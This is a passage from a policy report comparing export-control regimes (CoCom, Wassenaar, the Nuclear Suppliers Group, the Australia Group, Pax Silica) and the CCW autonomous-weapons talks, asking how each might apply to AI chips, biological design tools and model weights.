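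The partnership grew quickly on these terms, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Ten of them joined around the June summit (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan takes part but had not signed when the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* listed the members. Thirty-five countries, including some members, signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

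American officials have been blunter outside the agreed texts. In August the State Department prepared a letter telling those 35 countries to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026).

The declaration promises trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, an incentive to join that CoCom never offered. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees the initiative as a way to promote American technology and contain its Chinese competitors. Carnegie contrasts this offer with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted India's access to advanced chips. India signed the declaration at an AI summit the following year.

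### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the seven founders and three other members, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a more specific document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

The declaration covers sensitive technology and infrastructure, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The technology includes software, materials and know-how, and its theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The infrastructure includes assets such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

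The signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of advanced AI across the economy
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure industrial and logistics hubs
- security and resilience

The declaration calls protecting these assets "a shared endeavour" and asks for stronger enforcement of national policies. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, but it refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers. In Beijing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still criticised the group as an "exclusive small circle".

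### How far Pax Silica is a control regime

Measured against CoCom and Wassenaar, Pax Silica lacks most of the working parts.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common control list | Yes | Yes | No, only a shared framework for identifying sensitive technologies |
| Who decides on a sensitive sale | All members, through the exceptions review | The exporter's government | The exporter's government |
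| What members must tell one another | Details of proposed exceptions | Certain sales and refusals | Nothing specified |
| Target | The Soviet bloc and, for much of the period, China | No state | No state named |

The shared framework could become a list if a working group turned its general categories into technical entries. Members would then have to promise to license those items and agree on how to add new ones. Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, has shown little interest in setting up such a system. IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports that at the June summit he called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" and argued that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction.

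The membership is also wrong for controlling chipmaking machines. Of the six suppliers in Just Security's plan, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not. The European Commission's signature on the earlier declaration does little to make up for the missing Dutch and German ones, because national authorities in the EU decide on export licences.

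The ten are better placed to stop finished chips from being diverted. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are trading hubs. A project called Pax Pass is meant to verify high-value cargo, starting in Panama, and Bean suggests in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the project's tracking data could help enforce export controls on AI chips. But the project is at an early stage. The State Department described a commitment of up to $50 million, while the public funding notice showed an estimated total of zero. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received an award.

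Signing has not yet earned members easier treatment under American export rules, the reward that helped hold the 2022 coalition together. Singapore signed on 15 November. The new US rule on remote access, which took effect four days later, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore.

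## What does the Nuclear Suppliers Group show about rivals inside a regime?

Unlike CoCom, which kept the main rival out, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) included both the United States and the Soviet Union from its first meeting. China joined later. Any of the three can block a decision, yet the group has kept shared rules for nuclear exports in force since 1978. All three have also bent those rules for favoured partners, and the other members have been unable to stop them.

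### Why Cold War rivals agreed

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. It had made the plutonium in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States (Arms Control Association, *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?*, 2026). Neither India nor France, a major nuclear supplier, had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

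American officials worried that growing competition for reactor sales would help more countries get nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised secret talks, and in 1975 seven governments met in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany.

Moscow had its own reasons to attend, mainly its fear of a West German bomb. Between 1964 and 1966, the superpowers reached an understanding on nuclear sharing in NATO that denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) credits this bargain with opening the way to the NPT. In June 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, another non-signatory, technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can yield bomb material. A British embassy document, archived as *Page 11 from FCO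 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), summarises a Soviet news report that raised concerns about this sale and a French deal with South Africa.

Both superpowers already had large arsenals, so they gave up little by making it harder for other states to build their own. Each also needed the other's cooperation, because a buyer that one refused could have turned to the other.

The suppliers still had to settle how strict the rules should be. The main question was whether to require safeguards, the inspections and material accounting carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on everything nuclear in the buyer's country or only on what they sold. British officials wanted to discuss the stricter version in 1976, while the Soviet delegation doubted that some American proposals were practical, according to an archive's summary of *Pages 4-5 from FCO 66844 Nuclear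 Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023).

France influenced the result more than the Soviet Union did. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) concludes that French participation made the group possible but helped reduce the guidelines to the lowest common denominator. This resembles Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme, except that the stronger constraint came from an American ally. Members did not require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities until 1992.

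### Lists, conditions and refusals

The 1978 guidelines came with a "trigger list" of nuclear material, reactors, enrichment plants and other items made especially for nuclear use. Exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. The buyer's government must also give formal assurances about how the item will be used and protect it against theft. The buyer's government needs the supplier's consent before passing the most sensitive items to a third country. Members that buy from one another must give the same assurances.

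The group was then largely inactive until 1991, when inspectors began to uncover Iraq's secret weapons programme after the Gulf War. Iraq had bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to make equipment that was on the trigger list. Members responded by adding a second list, for dual-use items. Most of the group's major changes have followed a similar shock.

| Year | Main change | What prompted it |
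|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Trigger list and first guidelines | India's test |
| 1992 | Dual-use list, notices of refused sales, safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities | Iraq's secret programme |
| 2004 | "Catch-all" controls on unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme | Exposure of a Pakistani-led smuggling network |
| 2011 | Tighter conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology | Secret facilities found in the 1990s and 2000s |

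Since 1992, a member that refuses to license a dual-use export has notified the others. The other members are then expected not to approve the same kind of sale without first consulting the government that refused it, according to the group's description of its rules in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). For example, Japan might refuse to sell a trading company a flow-forming machine, which can make rotors for uranium centrifuges. If the company then approached a German manufacturer, German officials would be expected to consult Japan before approving the sale. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, Germany could approve the sale and report it afterwards.

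Exporters call this a "no-undercut" understanding, but members can still undercut each other. The group takes no collective decisions on licences, so Germany could listen to Japan's reasons and still approve the sale. The understanding only prevents a buyer from playing one government off against another without their noticing.

### The 2008 waiver for India

The 1992 safeguards rule shut India out of most nuclear trade because India would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to resume civil nuclear cooperation. The United States could have ignored the group's voluntary rule, but it asked for an exception instead.

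In return, India committed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, accept safeguards on the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The members met in Vienna in August 2008 and failed to agree. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted stricter terms, including an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon.

Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, telephoned reluctant governments before and during a second meeting in September. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out, and China also raised reservations late in the talks. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly repeated the promise not to test, which made it easier for the remaining objectors to give way. The group approved the waiver by consensus the next day.

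The smaller states did not get an automatic cut-off of trade if India tested a nuclear weapon. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), members will meet if at least one of them thinks circumstances require consultations. Any member can therefore call a meeting after an Indian test, but a single supplier with valuable Indian contracts could probably block a joint decision to stop trading.

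Each small objector had the same formal veto as the United States, but using it alone would have damaged its relations with both the United States and India. Similar pressure had worked on Britain in the European pollution talks of the 1980s. Commercial interests helped too, because the waiver opened the Indian market to every supplier, which gave Russia good reason to support an American proposal. France signed a nuclear agreement with India within weeks, and Russia, which was already building two reactors there, agreed that December to build more.

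### India's blocked membership

The waiver let India trade but gave it no say in the group's rules. In May 2016 India declared that it would follow the guidelines and applied to join. Pakistan, which has also stayed outside the NPT, sent its own declaration nine days after India's and applied too.

Members could admit India if they all agreed, because the group's criteria list NPT membership or an equivalent commitment as one of several factors they "should" consider. China insisted that members settle general criteria for states outside the NPT before considering individual applicants. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, says the persistent opposition comes from China and some European states. DeshGujarat's *NSG indicates no exception will be made in the case of India* reports that, after one plenary that discussed India's application, members again called the NPT the cornerstone of non-proliferation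 but said they would keep discussing how non-signatories might take part.

India's admission to other export-control regimes suggests that China was the decisive obstacle in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India joined the missile regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China belongs to none of them, whereas the European countries that had been most sceptical of India belong to all three. The comparison isn't perfect, since the NPT matters more to a nuclear group than to the others.

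This time, American support was not enough to get India into the group. In 2008 the other suppliers could expect new contracts from opening trade with India, but once they could sell to it, they had little to gain from giving it a vote. China was also much harder to pressure than Austria or New Zealand, and it wanted to protect the interests of its ally Pakistan, whose membership India could permanently block if it joined first. In late 2016 the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi circulated a draft compromise under which India would promise not to block Pakistan, but members never adopted it.

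No state has joined the group since Serbia in 2013. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's bid when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited in 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*. Such endorsements make little difference while China objects.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined in May 2004. It had already introduced legal controls on nuclear and related dual-use exports in the 1990s, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010). Membership therefore did not cause those first controls, although the prospect of joining may have encouraged China to tighten them.

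By then China had built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and had just contracted to build a second. Other members accepted both as earlier commitments, exempt from the safeguards rule. Around 2010 China agreed to build two more there and argued that an older cooperation agreement covered them as well. The United States replied that the new reactors needed a new exemption from the group, but China built them without asking for one. It later built two larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024. Pakistan accepts safeguards on these reactors but not on its weapons facilities.

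Other members could complain, but a joint condemnation would have needed China's agreement. Their position was also awkward because they had exempted India only two years earlier. Russia had also set a precedent in 2001, when it supplied fuel for India's Tarapur reactors even though nearly every other member considered the sale a breach of the guidelines.

The United States has since moved in the same direction. It led the campaign for the 2011 rules on enrichment and reprocessing, but in July 2026 it signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could let the kingdom enrich uranium to 20%. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association warns that this could weaken the credibility of rules that Washington helped create.

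### The group since 2022

Russia and Ukraine were both members of the group when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Brockmann reports in *The multilateral export control regimes* that members could not agree on a public statement at the June 2022 plenary in Warsaw. They did agree on two small technical changes, to the entries for flow-forming machines and centrifuge rotors.

They have continued in much the same way. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Tropepi (2026) told an NPT conference that members had adopted list changes after the 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries. The group's latest published plenary results appear to be from Cape Town in July 2025. DIRCO's short *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) marked the group's fiftieth anniversary by reaffirming its guidelines, and mentioned an exchange of views on geopolitics without naming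 Russia or Ukraine.

Slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) show one list change from that meeting. Members revised the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gases by expanding them, by changing its temperature range and adding helium. By comparison, a three-year review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments. Russia's vetoes probably account for part of the difference, though a full review would change more than an ordinary meeting anyway. SIPRI notes that China highlighted its active participation in the group in a late 2025 white paper on arms control.

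### Could AI suppliers copy it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for a nuclear-style approach to AI. They argue that rival powers share an interest in keeping the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists, and they want governments to track advanced chips much as they track bomb material. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a basis for AI policy, partly because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling.

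Washington and Beijing could both fear that a terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen. But the United States is trying to deny China the best chips, whereas the superpowers of 1975 were not trying to deny each other the bomb. China would have little reason to join a suppliers' group that treated it as a target, so the two could probably agree only on sales to others. The reactors in India and Pakistan suggest that both would then want exceptions for their friends, which would leave only terrorists and perhaps a few isolated states as targets. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that promise concerned only their own conduct.

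AI chips and the machines that make them are physical goods that governments can list, but the list is hard to keep current. In 2024 the NSG finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practices and decided that its special rules for enrichment exports needed no change, whereas the United States had to tighten its 2022 chip controls within a year. Model weights are even harder to control, because anyone who has the file can copy it. The NSG controls software and technical know-how too, but it relies heavily on inspectors who can visit plants and measure nuclear material after a sale, and no international body does this for data centres.

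The rivals would also have to restrain their own companies. Few companies export reactors, most of them work closely with their governments, and a reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide. An AI developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and governments cannot use export licensing to recall them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many capable models this way. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 encouraged open models too, so both governments would have to restrict a practice that has helped their technology spread.

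Refusal notices might be easier to copy. If the United States refused to sell chips to a company it suspected of working for terrorists, it could alert China before the company ordered Chinese chips. The two countries already have a channel for such warnings about nuclear dual-use goods. But a notice reveals some of what the sender knows, and the United States would probably not send China one about a front company for a Chinese buyer.

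## Can AI controls be added to an existing regime?

Unlike the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the regime for chemical and biological goods, includes neither Russia nor China. It already has control lists and regular expert meetings, and many non-members follow its controls. A government that wanted to control AI tools for designing pathogens could propose adding them to the lists without facing a Russian veto, though all the other members would still have to agree.

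### How the Australia Group works

After allegations of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–88, UN investigators found that some of the chemicals and equipment used to make the weapons had come from Western suppliers. In 1985, Australia brought supplier governments together as the Australia Group to prevent such supply. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025), the members extended their work to biological weapons in 1991, and later to manufacturing equipment, software and terrorist buyers. Australia permanently chairs the group, and its foreign ministry runs the small secretariat.

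The group keeps five lists, which cover chemical ingredients, chemical plant equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Officials usually agree on changes by consensus at a specialist meeting, and the annual plenary doesn't need to approve them. Members occasionally adopt changes between meetings through a silence procedure.

Many countries outside the Australia Group also use its lists. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to have effective export controls since 2004, and a government that sets up such controls needs a list of what to control. Brockmann reports that most states that have set them up use some version of the group's lists. Some consult them when drafting their own, while others adopt the EU list, which incorporates them.

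Since 2014, non-members have also been able to declare "adherence" to the Australia Group, a political promise to follow its guidelines and lists. Members don't vote on the declaration or check whether the state keeps its promise. Kazakhstan was the only adherent for a decade, until Albania and Montenegro adhered in 2025 (Australia Group, 2026). Singapore and the Philippines have adopted the lists without adhering, so an AI entry on the lists could spread well beyond the 42 member countries.

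### Has it done better without Russia?

The table shows the main published changes to the group's lists since 2022. The first row comes from Brockmann's review of that year, and the next two from the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024).

| Year | New or wider controls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Four marine toxins | Cholera toxin removed |
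| 2023 | Another toxin, neosaxitoxin; the chemical dipropylamine | Clearer test for toxic gas monitors; botulinum entry limited to neurotoxins |
| 2024 | Single-use centrifugal separators; automated peptide synthesizers, which build chains of amino acids | None named |
| 2025 | A wider range of DNA synthesizers | Other updates, not itemised by the chair |

In 2022, the members of the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made only minor list changes, and neither group could agree on a public statement. The Australia Group strongly condemned Russia's actions that year, and in 2026 its members expressed concern about alleged Russian involvement in the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia's membership in the first two groups but not the Australia Group almost certainly explains this difference, since Russia would hardly have accepted such a statement.

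It is harder to say how much membership explains the list changes. Wassenaar also added new controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, so counting additions doesn't show that the Australia Group did better. The expense to exporters also differs, since a control on a marine toxin costs them little and one on chipmaking equipment can cost them billions. The Australia Group's members have also all renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so none has a lawful programme for such weapons to protect.

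The reported vetoes are better evidence. Governments have blamed Russia for blocking several Wassenaar entries, and no similar pattern has been reported in the Australia Group, although its deliberations are confidential too. Brockmann considers the Australia Group the most consistent of the four regimes at reaching consensus on list changes. But he also notes that some analysts expected more from such like-minded members, and that the group has not had a major reform in ten years.

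Even without a hostile member, adding a control is slow. The US government first asked for public comments on controlling peptide synthesizers in September 2022. The Australia Group agreed to the control in June 2024, and the US rule took effect that December, 27 months after the first request for comments.

### AI-related items that could fit

Biological design tools are AI models that propose or analyse biological structures such as proteins and DNA sequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test a design before it has a physical effect. Controls could therefore apply to the software, the machines that make DNA or the laboratories that run the experiments.

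| Item | What the lists cover now | What members would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis equipment | Automated machines designed to make strands of more than 500 letters | Updates as the machines improve |
| Biological design software | Certain software designed for the listed DNA machines | An entry for stand-alone tools |
| Automated laboratories | Listed equipment when it is exported | A rule on use by customers abroad |
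| Model weights | No specific entry | A definition that clearly includes weights |

The Australia Group has made the most progress on DNA synthesis equipment. Members added the machines in 2017 and some of their software in 2021. An earlier version of the group's equipment list covered only machines that could make strands of more than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5%. The *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) lowers the length to 500 letters and drops the error condition, so it also covers less capable machines. The change probably dates from 2025, since the US rule that implemented the 2023 and 2024 decisions doesn't mention it.

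Researchers can also order DNA from a company instead of buying a machine to make it. In November 2026 the White House announced that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers, which check the customer and the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service, these requirements do not necessarily extend to developers of biological design tools. An export control would cover foreign buyers whom the American funding condition does not, but it would not address domestic misuse.

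Stand-alone design software would be harder to list. The existing software entry covers only programs made for the listed DNA machines, so it probably leaves out a tool that only produces a sequence on a screen. Members would also need a measurable threshold, like the number of qubits in the controls on quantum computers. Training compute, a common threshold for general AI models, works poorly because many design tools are small. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) identified this problem and added that people disagreed about which capabilities to allow. Members could instead define a tool by what it can do with pathogens already on the list, but licensing officers would then need a way to test for those abilities without generating dangerous designs.

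Automated laboratories may also be hard to cover with export controls. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes companies that let customers run experiments remotely on robotic equipment, increasingly with help from AI. If a foreign customer uses a Canadian laboratory this way, the equipment never leaves Canada. The Australia Group defines an export as sending a controlled item out of the country, so Canada's licensing rules might apply only if the results or advice counted as controlled technology.

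A cloud laboratory would usually help with only some steps of a weapons programme, but weak customer checks might not stop someone who hides their identity and purpose. Brockmann and colleagues recommend guidance and outreach to the companies that run these laboratories, many of which know little about export controls. An agreement among the group's members would also leave out providers in China and Singapore.

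### What members have discussed

The Australia Group has discussed AI for several years without adding an entry that names it. At the 2022 plenary, members heard a presentation on how AI for drug discovery could be misused. In 2024, they discussed DNA synthesis, AI and automation, and updated their criteria for deciding what to list (Australia Group, 2024).

The Australia Group (2025) then reported that members had discussed AI and noted "both its benefits and risks". The chair used almost the same sentence in June 2026. Much of the chair's statement repeats standard wording every year, so the repetition doesn't prove that the discussions had stalled. But neither the biological equipment list of October 2025 nor the chemical equipment list of March 2026 has an entry for AI models. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an August 2025 commentary in The Strategist, urged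 the group to make the subject a priority.

Members have reasons to hesitate before adding AI controls. As Brockmann explains, a technical entry is hard to write while the technology is changing quickly, and states may fear losing scientific cooperation or business. Many prefer to talk to companies and use catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items. A government could use such a control to stop the sale of a design tool to a suspicious buyer without waiting for a new entry. But it would need to know enough about the buyer to be suspicious, and a tool's developer may never learn who downloads it.

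### The limits of a weapons mandate

The Australia Group's controls concern chemical and biological weapons and do not target particular countries. In its guidelines, the group also commits not to hinder trade that could not contribute to such weapons. An AI tool that can design dangerous pathogens fits this mandate well, but an advanced chip does not, because most of its uses have nothing to do with biology.

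The most capable general-purpose AI models fit an existing regime only in part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies suggesting that AI systems can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, but calls for larger studies to confirm this. Members could cite such evidence to justify controlling a model's biological capabilities. They could hardly use it to justify restricting the same model's use for programming or translation, but an export licence for the whole model would restrict all of these uses.

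An American rule shows that national aims can go beyond the Australia Group's mandate. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), which covers some machines that measure cells and proteins. The bureau feared that other countries could use the resulting data to train AI for human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces and possibly biological weapons. It said it would normally refuse licences for certain destinations, including China. The Australia Group could address the concern about biological weapons, but the other military uses lie outside its mandate, and a rule that singled out China would break with its country-neutral approach.

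Stretching the group's mandate could also reduce its support among non-members. Since 2021, China has sponsored three UN resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses. Many states understood them as criticism of the export control regimes. All 42 of the group's member countries voted against them or abstained, while Kazakhstan, then its only adherent, voted for all three. If the group adopted controls that seemed intended to hold back China's AI industry, states with similar complaints might be less willing to copy its lists.

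### Published weights and other intangible transfers

The group's rules already cover some transfers that involve no physical goods. For example, a company may need a licence to email controlled technical data abroad. But customs officers cannot inspect the file at a border, so the control depends heavily on the company's own checks and on investigators who can trace a transfer afterwards. Governments also disagree on how the rules apply to controlled files that companies store or share through cloud services.

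The existing definitions don't fit model weights neatly. The group defines software as a collection of programs, meaning sequences of instructions, whereas weights are learned numbers. Its definition of technical data includes "models, formulae, tables", which might cover weights, but controlled technology must also be specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. A government could more easily argue that a model trained to design a listed toxin meets this test than that a general chatbot does.

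The exemption for information in the public domain would limit even a clear entry for weights. The current rules do not control software and technology that the developer makes available without restrictions on further distribution. A company might therefore need a licence to send a controlled model to one laboratory in Brazil, but could publish the same model for everyone without one.

This exemption would leave many of the most concerning tools uncontrolled. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Members could narrow the exemption, but they would have to decide when publishing a model counts as exporting it, and academic developers would object to licensing requirements for ordinary scientific exchange. Narrowing it would also not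 restrict models already online or released in China.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats the Australia Group as only a partial model because digital and biological materials are much harder to account for than nuclear material. Requiring safeguards before a developer releases a tool is probably more useful than controlling its export afterwards. A study in the *International AI Safety Report* found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

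Controls on intangible transfers can also hinder safety work. American AI companies test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and many of the best experts for this work are foreign nationals. According to an article in Lawfare, these tests can risk breaching US export law even when they take place entirely in the United States. A stricter rule for AI would therefore need an exemption for legitimate safety testing.

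### Reading old rules in a new way

Governments can sometimes adapt a regime by reinterpreting its text, as the United States has done with the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules on drones. The regime's strictest category includes drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse exports in this category except on rare occasions, as Brockmann explains.

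The United States wanted to sell large drones more freely but could not get the other members to relax the rule for slower ones. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they belonged to the less restricted category, though the regime's text did not change. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review sales of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed military aircraft.

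Washington argued that the 1987 rules were written for missiles, and that a slow drone which returns to base is more like an aircraft. Buyers who could not get American drones were also turning to China, which is not a member. Because the guidelines are not legally binding, the United States did not need anyone's consent. Critics replied that a large drone can still deliver a dangerous weapon, and that other suppliers could use the American example to excuse exports of their own.

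A government could use the same method for AI by deciding that "technical data" includes the weights of a model for designing listed toxins. It could then require licences without waiting for a new entry. The EU did something similar when it interpreted Article 17(1) broadly enough to cover items blocked at Wassenaar.

But reinterpretation works much better for loosening a control than for tightening one. A government can export more drones by changing its own policy, but to keep a biological model from a dangerous buyer, it needs other suppliers to adopt the same interpretation, or the buyer can go to one of them. Its own exporters could also challenge an interpretation that strays too far from the text. For AI, reinterpretation is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while members negotiate a proper entry.

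### Admitting China

A regime can also extend its reach by admitting the rival. SIPRI suggests that members review China's stalled applications to the Australia Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar. It argues that even small steps might encourage China to drop national controls that exceed the regimes' standards, such as its restrictions on critical minerals, and eventually to align its controls more closely with the regimes'.

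In biology, China also matters as a supplier. It has a large biotechnology industry, including bio-foundries, which use automation to design and manufacture biological systems. If Chinese companies followed the Australia Group's lists, a buyer refused by a European supplier would have fewer alternatives. China and the United States also share an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists. In their February 2026 *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, American and Chinese experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for cooperation against this threat.

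Admitting China would give it a veto, which it could use to block an AI entry that affected its own industry. The other members would probably be unable to remove China afterwards. Members also exchange confidential assessments of suspected weapons programmes and smuggling networks. They might share less if they thought China would pass information to Russia, Iran or North Korea, all of which the group discussed as proliferation concerns in 2026.

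Admitting China would be difficult in any case. The Australia Group requires an applicant to control every item on its lists, enforce those controls and accept its confidentiality rules. China has also blocked India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and India could veto China's application in all three regimes.

Adherence would avoid most of these problems. China could declare that it follows the Australia Group's guidelines and lists. Members would not need to vote on this, and China would gain no veto or automatic access to their confidential meetings. The group has already included China in its outreach, in 2012–13. But China might see adherence as second-class membership, and nobody would formally check whether it kept its promise. To make the offer more attractive, members could provide technical briefings on list changes and help with licensing, as they already do for Kazakhstan.

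## Can blocked weapons rules be negotiated in another forum?

The Australia Group's members can keep China out, but any state can join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Either Russia or the United States can block a CCW treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments that want such a treaty could negotiate it in a forum that decides by vote, as others did for landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade. The strongest military powers might then stay out, and the earlier treaties give some idea of how much that matters.

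### Twelve years of talks

The CCW's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group has met every year since but has never had a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Much of the diplomacy has been about the wording of its mandates.

| Year of decision | The experts' task |
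|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts' task has grown from measures to parts of an instrument to a whole instrument, but the members have never agreed that the result should be binding. An "instrument" can be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, and the 2023 mandate expressly left open which it would be. The 2021 wording comes from United Nations (2022), the 2023 wording from a Dutch diplomat's speech (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), and the 2026 wording from Løvold.

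The experts adopted their final report under the 2023 mandate on 4 September 2026, their chair told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report significantly watered down. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian representatives removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the draft.

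Support for negotiations was growing nonetheless. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Of these, 66 were CCW members, just over half of the CCW's 128. They could have opened negotiations if the CCW made decisions by majority vote.

### The conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Russia's first dispute was with the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Russia had already sought limits on observers at two smaller CCW meetings the week before. It wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day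 and "in a non-politicised manner", and the whole observer segment to stop if any member alleged a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference as well, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The delegates avoided the veto by meeting informally, as they had in 2024, but this gave Russia much of what it wanted, because the EU and other observers could not attend. Neither could several countries that had not joined the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair in protest, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

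Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported them in a video message calling for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty campaign group Lex International, describes how the text changed over the week.

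| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
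| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

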